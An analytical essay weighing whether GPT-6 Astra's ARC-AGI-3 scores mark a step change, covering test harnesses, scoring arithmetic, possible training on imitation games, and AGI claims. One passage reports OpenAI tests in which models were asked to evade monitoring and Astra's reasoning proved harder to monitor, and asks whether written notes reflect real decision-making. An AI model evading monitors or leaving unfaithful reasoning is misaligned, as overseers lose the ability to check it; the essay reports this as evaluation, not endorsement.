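Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder reported that the model had translated tasks into algebraic notation and formulated reflection equations, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. It solved five Public games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed these results to stronger logical reasoning.

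The comparison with Astra is lopsided, however. ARC Prize published a catalogue of failures from 160 replays for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only a few striking successes for Astra. It did not report how often the notes were wrong or how often Astra got stuck, even though the Standard run fell 37 points short. Some of the earlier failures may have come from the test setup, as OpenAI argued in Sol's case.

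### Whether the notes explain the moves

A model's notes may not reflect how it chose its moves. In ARC Prize's replays, Opus 4.7 won a level of ka59 while its written theory was false. So even when a written theory is correct, the model might have chosen its moves in some other way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, shares part of this worry. He has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and called Astra's notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But he also wrote that little is known about how the system works and that nobody knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question.

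OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. It said this was partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. The finding is about the model's reasoning text, not its game notes, but a model that can do more without writing will leave a less complete record of how it solved a problem.

There is a fairly good reply for the Standard harness, where Astra can carry a plan from one move to the next only by writing it down or working it out again from the old screens. The notes are also easy to check against the game. If the button that lengthens the colour-14 part were not at (59,11), Astra's next click there would fail. A model with a false theory can win one forgiving level, but it is unlikely to win seven in a row.

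This makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that Astra uses its notes to decide what to do. ARC Prize doesn't report a direct test, such as swapping two coordinates in the notes mid-game to see whether Astra clicks in the wrong place.

At max effort, Astra's score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, which kept its hidden reasoning and condensed old messages. Its notes in the Standard harness must therefore have left out some of what it needed. ARC Prize can't see the retained reasoning, so it has the least insight into Astra's thinking in the runs where Astra scored highest.

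### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize calls this a "material milestone" and concludes that Astra has passed human parity by the benchmark's measure. It gives no equivalent figures for the Standard run that scored 62.7%, or for Sol and Opus 5, which it tested only with the Standard harness.

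The 96% score shows how well Astra performs in a favourable setup. ARC Prize tested only Astra this way, so the score isn't evidence of a step change over its predecessors.

The comparison with people also needs care, because the testers would probably have used fewer moves if they had known that moves counted. Their instructions didn't mention it, and the time limit and the bonus for finishing encouraged them to press keys to see what happened, whereas Astra could think between moves without penalty.

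ARC Prize responds that the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs to solve a game. That is reasonable to measure, and using less than half as many actions as the typical successful tester is a big margin. The margin adds little to the benchmark score because each level's score is capped at 115%. A model that uses half the baseline number of actions gets the same score for the level as one that uses 85% of it.

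Before the launch, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because a model that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Kamradt writes that this remains true of brute-force methods, but that frontier models follow "a more binary-like pattern" in which they either miss a game's mechanics or, once they understand them, play about as efficiently as people do.

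The earlier replays mostly fit this view. Opus 4.8 cleared the first level of ar25 in 24 actions once it had the mirror rule, and made no progress on the fourth level of dc22, where it never settled on a theory. But Opus 4.7's 136 actions on ar25 fall between these two cases, and weaker models sometimes finish a level by persistence.

### Where the missing 37 points went

If the pattern also holds in the Standard harness, most of the 37 points Astra missed there were for levels it never finished. Per-game scorecards would show whether this is true, but ARC Prize publishes them only for the Public set. It releases Semi-Private scores only as totals, as the Stanford AIMS Lab page, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, notes.

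Astra solved about 35% of the combinations of game and effort setting in the Standard harness, by a rough estimate from figures in Kamradt's post. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations that Astra solved in both setups, out of 480 if it played all 80 Public and Semi-Private games at all six effort settings in each setup. The Provider Adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the Semi-Private set, so Astra must have solved nearly all of the games in that setup, and the 167 should be close to the number it solved in the Standard harness.

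Astra's Standard score on the Semi-Private set averaged 44.7% across the six settings. Assuming that Astra solved about the same share of games in both sets, solved games can contribute at most 35 of those points. The other 10 or so must have come from games that Astra started well but did not finish. So across all settings it left about two-thirds of the games unfinished, and in many of them it got stuck only after clearing some levels.

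Astra presumably solved a larger share of games at max effort, where it scored 62.7%, but ARC Prize gives no separate count. Slow play could explain some of the loss, because a model that has to rediscover a rule wastes moves. Slow play is unlikely to explain most of the loss unless Astra is far less efficient without its retained reasoning, because Astra needed less than half as many moves as the baseline when it kept that reasoning.

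Earlier models also lost most of their points by getting stuck. None of the five models on the Stanford page reached as many as 66 of the 183 levels in the Public games.

### A difference of kind or of degree

ARC Prize's description of Astra's notes suggests a difference of degree. Kamradt writes that other models had shown similar behaviour and that Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density. Opus 4.8 was already using coordinates in June, and Opus 5 was writing equations in July. Opus 5 had also reached human-level efficiency on four Public games. The main change with Astra was that it could do this on many more games.

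Part of Astra's measured lead over Opus 5 may also come from different effort settings. ARC Prize had little time with Opus 5 and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness, which would make its lead 24.6 points instead of 32.5. This correction is rough because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

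The scoring can also turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. Suppose that every game has six levels, that a model has the same chance *p* of working out each one, and that it plays at human efficiency until it gets stuck. It reaches and clears level *k* with probability *p* to the power *k*, so its expected score is

E = (p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵ + 6p⁶) / 21

The formula gives a rough idea of how much better a model must get at a single level to reach each Standard score, although real games differ in difficulty and the weaker models did not play at human efficiency.

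| Model | Standard score | Chance of clearing each level (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 90% |

On these assumptions, Astra's gain over Opus 5 is the smallest of the three, at 16 points compared with 27 for each of the other two. The score rises so steeply because one failure ends the game and the last levels count most. A defender of the step-change view could point out that Opus 5 would get stuck on 26% of the levels it reached and Astra on about 10%, the largest proportional drop in the table. The failure rate is arguably more useful than the gain in points to someone who wants a model to finish a long task unaided.

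The best argument that Astra differs in kind from earlier models is that it could maintain a working theory throughout a game. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both won early levels and then lost track of how the game worked, which is what ARC Prize meant by solving a level without learning the game. Astra was still tracking lengths, rotations and buttons on level 8 of s5i5. But Opus 5 had already completed several games in July, so this ability didn't first appear with Astra.

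Other companies soon caught up. After Gemini 4 Argon's Provider Adapter run in October, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November, probably with the same setup. If there was a step change, several frontier models made it within about ten weeks of one another.

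## The view that the test setup hid what earlier models could do

When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, the model made no progress on the Public game tr87. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in a different harness, and it finished all six levels in 138 actions, compared with a human baseline of 414. Each setup was run only once, so luck may explain some of the difference, but the software around the model probably explains most of it.

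An OpenAI experiment with two memory settings and results from several custom harnesses suggest that models before Astra could already solve many of the games, and that they scored low partly because the Standard harness made them forget. But Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness, so this handicap can explain why the early scores were so low but can't by itself explain why scores rose.

### Two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol

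Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only what it saw on the screen. OpenAI's staff reviewed Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3 and saw it spend a long time on each action and make almost no progress. They attributed this to the Standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off its oldest messages.

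OpenAI then ran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with two settings on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction summarizes old messages when the conversation gets too long, instead of cutting them off. OpenAI set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which makes little difference for text that is mostly grids.

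Sol's score on the Public set at max effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The drop in tokens is good evidence for the forgetting explanation. If Sol had scored higher by thinking harder, it would have written more. It wrote far less, as expected if it had previously been working out the same rules again at every move.

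OpenAI also points out that it trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work the same way. The Standard harness therefore tested Sol in conditions unlike its training. This may be why ARC Prize found GPT models replying with only an action and no notes, since a model that normally keeps its reasoning gets little practice writing notes to itself.

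OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But in ARC Prize's September test, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to as much as 99.9% with the same two settings, which is strong evidence that they raise scores. OpenAI gives one figure for both settings together, so it isn't clear which helped Sol more. Sol's 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

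### The reported win over Opus 5

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is from the Public set and Opus 5's is from the Semi-Private set, so the comparison doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5. The article also used a Semi-Private score, 7.8%, as Sol's starting point, which makes a threefold gain look fivefold.

In the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the Public set and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set, so its 38.3% on the Public set can be roughly converted to a Semi-Private score. The result is about 22% if the ratio between the sets stayed the same, and about 33% if the gap in points did. OpenAI's later estimate of around 30% falls within that range. Sol with its reasoning retained was therefore probably at about the level of Opus 5 in the Standard harness. It is unknown how Opus 5 would have scored with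 similar settings.

The score of about 20% for "Fable-class" models has the same problem. Zeng and colleagues trace it to an ARC Prize post of 24 July about the Public games, so it can't be the previous record that Opus 5 had to beat on the Semi-Private set.

### Schema turns the rules into a program

OpenAI's settings only help a model remember. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, also has the model write down the rules of each game as a working program, P. Given an action, P predicts what will happen:

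(next screen, next state) = P(state, current screen, action)

The state covers anything that matters but isn't visible on the current screen, such as an object that the player saw earlier.

The model writes a first version of P after a few exploratory moves. Schema replays every recorded move through P and reports each wrong prediction, and the model revises P until it correctly predicts the result of every recorded move. The model can then search for a solution inside the program, for example with breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two, and so on. None of these simulated moves count towards the score. When the model has a plan, Schema plays it one action at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one.

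In level 3 of ls20, the game with the key and the exit door, for example, the program had no rule for a tile that changes the key's colour. It predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The replay report listed 138 of 139 moves as correct and identified the one that wasn't. After the model added the colour rule, the program predicted all 139 correctly, and a search through 795 distinct positions found a 15-step route to the goal.

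Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema matter by removing one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. Full Schema scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the planning tools and 58.8% when prose notes replaced the program. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when plans no longer stopped at the first wrong prediction. In one such run, on level 2 of ls20, the model assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. The result of its first move contradicted this, but it carried out the other 42 moves of its plan and ran out of energy, a failure that forgetting did not cause.

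The model still affects the results. In ARC Prize's test, Opus 4.8 got stuck on level 4 of the game dc22. With the Schema harness, it cleared that level but never finished the game, and it completed only five of the ten levels of lf52. Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 finished both games with Schema.

Because Zeng and colleagues also tested Sol in Codex, Sol's Public scores at max effort now cover four setups.

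| Setup | What it adds | Sol's Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | — | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Files and code execution | 62.3% |
| Schema | Tools for checking a program and planning inside it | 96.7% |

Retained reasoning and compaction add 25 points, files and code add another 24, and Schema's own tools add 34. These gains are approximate because different teams ran the tests. But on these figures, forgetting accounts for less than a third of the gap between Sol's Standard score and its score with Schema.

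Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 62.3% with Codex, which OpenAI sells for programming and nobody designed for puzzle games. With Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and Fable 5 scored 58.7%. A sceptic can dismiss Schema as software made for the test, but that objection doesn't apply well to Codex or Claude Code.

### PRO-LONG keeps a searchable log

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a complete record more directly. Its harness is built on an ordinary coding agent, a model that can read and write files and run code. The harness appends every screen, action and result to a log file, along with a summary of the model's plan. The model can search the log with text commands or Python scripts, so the whole record doesn't have to fit into its input. Some logs exceeded 320,000 lines.

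The same coding agent was tested with and without the log. With up to 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the Public set without the log and 41.2% with it, over five runs each. The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. On m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 averaged 34.2% without the log and scored 100% in all five runs with it.

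The log helped little unless the model had tools to process it. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent that had no log but could run code. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%.

Some of the earlier failures that ARC Prize catalogued began too early for lost screens to explain them. In cd82, the game with the paint container, ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 knew both important keys by step 6 but never combined them. By that step the harness had discarded the model's private reasoning, but none of its screens or visible replies. GPT-5.5 also misread cd82 in the official replays, but Fox and colleagues found that it completed the game consistently as a coding agent, with or without the log. GPT-5.5 could evidently work out the game, although the Standard run hadn't shown this.

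Opus 4.6 set the March record with 0.5% on the Semi-Private set, but scored 42.4% on the Public set with PRO-LONG. No plausible difference in difficulty between the two sets explains a gap that large.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and described how it played tu93, a maze with guards and patrols. Astra first wrote a route-finding program, `maze_solver.py`, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize gives no score for this test and says that results in PRO-LONG reflect the model and its tools together.

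Earlier models could also solve tu93 when they could run code. With Schema, Opus 4.8 finished the game in 243 actions, compared with a human baseline of 462. It also scored 100% on wa30 and 89.9% on s5i5, the two games ARC Prize used for its examples of Astra's notes.

### Two harnesses for Opus 5

Strands is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with Opus 5 in which the model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 Public games, about 29 per game. The published code loads tools from PRO-LONG, a research harness that Fox and colleagues had tested on this benchmark, and the program around the model keeps the same kind of log as PRO-LONG. The score was therefore partly due to that harness, although the title suggests that ordinary production software was enough.

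According to Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026), engineers at Amazon's cloud division achieved the 99.95% score in a single eight-hour run for $830, using instructions that contained no information about the games. The run cost about $33 per game, compared with about $475 for Astra in the Standard harness on the Semi-Private set.

NVIDIA used Opus 5 in an agent called AVO, which it had first used to speed up software for its own chips. AVO keeps its findings in persistent memory. A supervisor component detects long stretches without progress and can steer the main agent towards another strategy. AVO scored 100%, completing all 183 Public levels in 6,624 actions, about 39% of the number in the human baseline.

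NVIDIA prominently claims that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but warns further down that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and test setups. The runs also used different games, since ARC Prize's 30% is a Semi-Private score. Strands makes the same comparison without the warning.

### Who tested what

Each team ran its own tests, all on the Public set.

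| Custom harness | Model | Score | Attempts or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, July | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99% | Up to two attempts per game |
| Schema, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | Up to two attempts per game |
| Schema, September | Fable 5 | 99.2% | One run |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 94.6% | One run |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 97.4% | Better of two runs |
| AVO | Opus 5 | 100% | ARC Prize's official scorecard |
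| Strands | Opus 5 | 99.95% | One run |

An official scorecard confirms that the moves won the games, but the people who built the harness were familiar with those games. They could watch their software fail on a Public game, change it and try again. This process can make even a harness that contains no game rules well suited to these 25 games.

The models themselves had less opportunity to learn the games in advance. Zeng and colleagues list training cut-offs in January or February 2026 for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol, before the benchmark's launch in March. Opus 5's cut-off is in May, so it could have seen the games in training, which makes its near-perfect scores less convincing than the older models' scores.

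Near-perfect Public scores therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 or Sol could have matched Astra on the Semi-Private set. But they make it very hard to believe that the early scores, many below 1%, reflected what those models could do with unfamiliar games.

### ARC Prize's line between fair and unfair setups

ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for the test. It had some evidence for this concern at launch. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

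PRO-LONG, also from Duke, weakens that argument. With it, the same model scored 42.4% across 25 games using a general-purpose log instead of hand-written strategies. The other Duke test is therefore a good reason to exclude software that contains a game's solution, but a weaker reason to exclude software that only helps a model keep records and run code.

François Chollet drew a similar distinction when he replied to OpenAI in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge about its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

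OpenAI's two settings pass this test easily, and in September ARC Prize began reporting such results under the name Provider Adapter. It kept the Standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. The forum commenter momom2 had compared ARC Prize's refusal of harnesses to refusing chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. The analogy works well for retained reasoning, which comes from the model itself, but less well for Schema, where people decided in advance that the model should write a simulator, check it and search it.

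Most of the other cases are harder to classify. AVO's core was unrelated to puzzle games, but NVIDIA based parts of its game interface on VISTA, another harness that had already run on this benchmark. Strands combines a public toolkit with parts of PRO-LONG. Schema also works on two other game benchmarks, but its ARC-AGI-3 version has features for choosing where to click and for restarting a level. All three contain some knowledge of the format, so on a strict reading Chollet's rule excludes them. But every harness needs some knowledge of the format to pass the screens to the model and carry out its moves, and even the Standard prompt describes the task as a game.

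Codex and Claude Code are the most awkward cases for ARC Prize. Both are general-purpose and open to any customer, which is essentially what Chollet's test requires, but they let a model run code, which neither of ARC Prize's official setups is designed to do.

If the aim is to compare models with people, the Provider Adapter is fairer than either the Standard harness or the custom ones because it better matches the conditions the human testers had. The testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, as a model can when its reasoning is retained. They had no code interpreter and, as ARC Prize notes, not even a scratch pad, so they could not run a program to search thousands of positions, as a model can with a custom harness.

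### Schema's second attempts

Schema's July scores raise a different problem, because Zeng and colleagues chose between attempts. The Hacker News user westurner quoted their announcement, which gave 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with Sol. Both scores relied on a fallback rule. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed any game where Opus scored below 80%, and the higher score counted. For Sol, the first attempt used extra-high effort and the second used max.

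Chollet's rule is about software, so it doesn't directly cover this procedure. But the procedure depends on the benchmark more than anything in Schema's code does, because it uses the benchmark's score, which a model can't see while it plays, to decide which games to replay. Outside a benchmark, someone could reasonably hand a failed job to a stronger model, but would first need a way to tell that the job had failed. It is easy to see that a game is unfinished, but harder to see that a finished game took too many moves by human standards.

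Taking the best of several runs can raise a score considerably. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in single runs, but 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took the best of five runs for each game. For Fable 5, which was already close to the maximum, taking the better of two runs added 2.8 points.

The September edition of the Schema study lists each model's score on every game, so readers can check how much the rule mattered. Applying the July rule to those results would send six of Opus 4.8's games to Fable 5, including three that Opus 4.8 had finished inefficiently. The combined score would be 96.8%, compared with 86.1% for Opus 4.8 alone and 99.2% for Fable 5 alone. For Sol, the rule would give 95.7%, compared with 91.8% at extra-high effort and 96.7% at max.

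In both cases, the stronger configuration scored higher alone than the combination did. The fallback rule therefore made Opus 4.8's part in Schema's near-perfect results look larger than it was, but it didn't create those results. The human testers, by contrast, got only one attempt at each game.

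## The view that the gain is narrow

Even if the harness is fair, there is still the question of how a model was prepared for the test. People who think Astra's gain is narrow make two arguments, which they often conflate. The first is that OpenAI could have trained Astra on games of the same type once ARC Prize had published the format. The second is that the games are so small and orderly that success at them may mean little elsewhere. Either argument could be right without the other. Even if OpenAI never used such games in training, the benchmark would still consist entirely of closed puzzles.

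### How a company could train for the format

ARC Prize itself described the method in its *ARC-AGI-3* report, in connection with its older benchmarks. A developer can ask a model to write new tasks in the style of the benchmark, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat. The loop can produce millions of tasks, so the model practises on something close to almost any task the format allows and has little left to work out during the test.

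The same loop would work well for games. ARC Prize's own games run on a Python engine built for at least 1,000 frames per second, so simulated play is fast. A model could write a new game, and a search program could confirm that the game is winnable but that random play almost never wins it. ARC Prize screens its own candidate games this way. Grading would then be automatic, because a level either ends or doesn't. In reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a reward, the developer could reward each finished level and add a bonus for using fewer moves. Over thousands of games, this would favour habits such as testing every button early and dropping a theory when a prediction fails.

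The Decoder suggested in July that human annotators could have labelled useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles to help train Claude Opus 5. It noted that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public, but said this doesn't show that the company trained on the exact tasks. Astra came out six weeks later, so the same suspicion and caveat apply to it.

However, the format was already partly familiar by March 2026, because ARC Prize had released three preview games in July 2025 and run a 30-day competition with them. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on hidden games. Developers could therefore have started practising eight months before the launch. Frontier models still scored below 1% in March, so either the big companies hadn't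 practised or it hadn't helped.

### What happened to the older benchmarks

There is precedent for training on ARC tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* stated that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize had published partly so that systems could learn from it. ARC-AGI-3 has no training set, only the 25 Public games, which ARC Prize intends as a demonstration.

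In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued that training had since weakened both older benchmarks. Their evidence was a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. They concluded that the model had absorbed a lot of ARC data, "accidentally or intentionally", and that they couldn't measure how much this had helped.

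ARC Prize reported nothing like this for Astra. The four fragments of Astra's notes that it published refer to coloured parts by number, so they don't contain the same giveaway, but they are too few to rule out much.

Inkling 2 Small, a fairly small model that Thinking Machines released in November, scores much higher on the older ARC-AGI formats than on the new one. ARC Prize lists it at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The older format has been public since 2019, while ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, so years of available training data could explain the gap, although static puzzles may simply be easier. Either way, if any lab could easily raise its score by training on imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games, more of the weaker models should have improved by November.

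### What each kind of training would mean

If OpenAI had trained Astra on the 55 Semi-Private games themselves, the score would not measure learning, because the games respond the same way every time and a model could win by repeating memorised moves.

Training on close imitations is harder to judge. ARC Prize calls it domain-specific overfitting and wants its leaderboard to discount it, because it is trying to measure how a model performs when, like a person walking into a test centre unprepared, it has no knowledge of the benchmark. If a model had practised on a million grid games, its score would show that it could learn new games of a familiar type, which is a real but narrower ability.

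Such practice would cast the most doubt on what Astra's low move counts mean. An experienced player needs fewer moves than a newcomer because they already know that a shrinking bar is probably a move limit and that an odd-looking tile is worth stepping on. A low move count could therefore reflect either fast learning or prior knowledge.

Developers can also train a model in the general skill of exploring something unfamiliar, forming a theory and testing it, with material from many kinds of software, games and problems. It would be strange to call that cheating, because ARC Prize wants models to have this skill. Many of the human testers presumably learned some of it from video games.

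There is no sharp line between training on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 and training the general skill. A generator that makes only 64-by-64 grid puzzles clearly produces imitations, but a developer could widen it step by step until it covered broken spreadsheets and unlabelled machines. Finding where a model's training fell on this range requires tests outside the ARC-AGI-3 format. The AI researcher Guanghan Ning found that Opus 5 had improved far less on his private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3.

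### What the Semi-Private set protects against

Keeping the 55 games unpublished mainly guards against training on the games themselves. ARC Prize also relies on agreements to retain no data and on penalties. A company that targeted the hidden games could lose its results and be permanently banned.

The agreements are only promises, and ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". Before Astra's test, it had sent the games to OpenAI's models at least three times: to GPT-5.4 for the launch, GPT-5.5 in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

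A leak from those runs would probably have been of limited use. A player sees a level only after clearing the previous one, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored below 0.5%, so their records must consist mostly of opening levels. Sol got further, but its total was equivalent to only about four perfect games out of 55. Even with every old record in its training data, Astra would have had to solve many levels that OpenAI's earlier models had probably never reached. Knowing the opening levels would have helped, since they teach the basic controls, but it could hardly have produced a score of 62.7%.

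ARC Prize also monitors the gap between Public and Semi-Private scores. A model overfitted to the Public games should score higher on them, and a shrinking gap may mean that the Semi-Private games have leaked too. This check stops working when scores are near the maximum. Astra scored 99.9% on the Semi-Private set with the Provider Adapter, so its Public score could be at most 0.1 points higher, whether or not the Semi-Private games had leaked.

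Secrecy offers less protection against imitations, because people can write similar games without seeing the hidden ones. To guard against imitations, ARC Prize relies on making the games different from one another. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. It also gave the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the Public games, and it published far less than before. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden.

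This should work against a developer who makes thousands of slight variations on the Public games. It protects less well against a generator that invents a wide range of mechanics, because every hidden game still uses the same grid, the same few actions and the same series of levels.

The 2026 ARC Prize competition suggests that preparing for the format can help on unseen games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. That score comes from the fully private games and a different setup, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. But it shows that a system built for the contest can do well on hidden games without being a general-purpose model like Astra.

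### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3 or games of this type. In it, OpenAI states that it uses specialised models to make synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", including tasks and formats for which training data is scarce. Games made to imitate those in ARC-AGI-3 would fit that description, but so would many other things, so the statement shouldn't be read as an admission that OpenAI trained on such games.

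According to the summary, OpenAI crawled the web until about May 2026, two months after the benchmark's launch, and collected some other data as late as August. The training data could therefore have accidentally included discussions of the Public games or code for playing them.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that the changes in Astra's test setup "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This refers only to the two memory settings and does not rule out targeted training. OpenAI mentioned targeted training for professional work in the announcement, but did not say whether it also did this for puzzle games.

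*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits Astra's overall improvement to the company's largest training run, together with reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said that tests during the first stage of training had suggested a bigger jump from Sol to Astra than the previous jump to Sol. This is a reason to expect some broad improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from it. A plain statement like the one about o3 would settle whether Astra had practised on such games.

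Even if Astra had trained on imitations of the games, its success on unseen games would still show some generalisation. The imitations did not contain the rules of the hidden games, so Astra had to find them by playing. Targeted training also can't explain all of the underlying ability. Claude Opus 4.6 was already available when the full benchmark launched, and it scored far higher with PRO-LONG than it did officially.

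Ning, who suspected that Opus 5 had been trained specifically for this genre, described how a narrow gain can become a broad one. He compared ARC-AGI-3 to early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Companies first trained models for those, then for harder and frequently updated competitions, and the models eventually became useful coding agents. If puzzle games follow the same path, the argument about training is mostly about how far along that path Astra was in September.

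### Small worlds with fixed goals

The argument that the benchmark's scope is narrow would hold even if Astra's training data were fully disclosed. In its September post, ARC Prize itself wrote that the benchmark has "a tightly bounded scope and format" and doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

One limit is that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who sees a tile turn the key once can rely on it, and a single wrong prediction refutes a theory. ARC Prize's demonstration program could score 100% on the Public set by replaying human moves only because the games are deterministic. Someone learning which emails persuade customers can't rely on one result, since the same email can work on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

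A mistake in the games also does little more than add some extra actions. Every level has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it, and the level counter shows when the player has reached it. In much real work, choosing the goal is part of the job. An employee asked to improve a product has to decide what would count as an improvement, and may not find out for months whether the decision was right.

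Marcus was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, but he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and thought Astra would do best in domains where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize had made a similar point about earlier reasoning models in its technical report, writing that they could automate a field if their training covered it well and the field offered exact feedback.

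Both arguments rely on the exact feedback from the level counter, which makes ARC-AGI-3 unlike most jobs and would make its games very convenient for reinforcement learning.

Marcus's view was a prediction that he made on launch day, and he called it very tentative. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. He suggested testing the prediction with ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had managed any of them.

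The best reply is that a narrow test can still measure a broad ability. ARC Prize deliberately made the games small and abstract so that models couldn't rely on knowledge of language or the world, and open-ended work also requires exploring and planning. This is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't establish that higher scores reflect better performance in open-ended work. Developers were already using frontier models for serious programming in March, when the same generation of models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness was partly responsible for the low scores, but a model can evidently be useful at work despite a very low official score. A model may also be able to score well without being useful at work.

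### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported.

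Part of the disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human can. A model could meet OpenAI's definition with skills it learned slowly and expensively in training, or it could learn new things as quickly as a person and still be too unreliable for most jobs.

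The ARC-AGI-3 score is direct evidence only about part of ARC Prize's definition. It compares how much practice Astra and people need, which addresses the "as efficiently" part, but it covers only one family of skills, so it can't establish the "any skill" part. It is at best indirect evidence about economically valuable work, because solving grid puzzles isn't such work. Supporting Brockman's claim would require results from actual jobs, which even a perfect score with any harness wouldn't provide.

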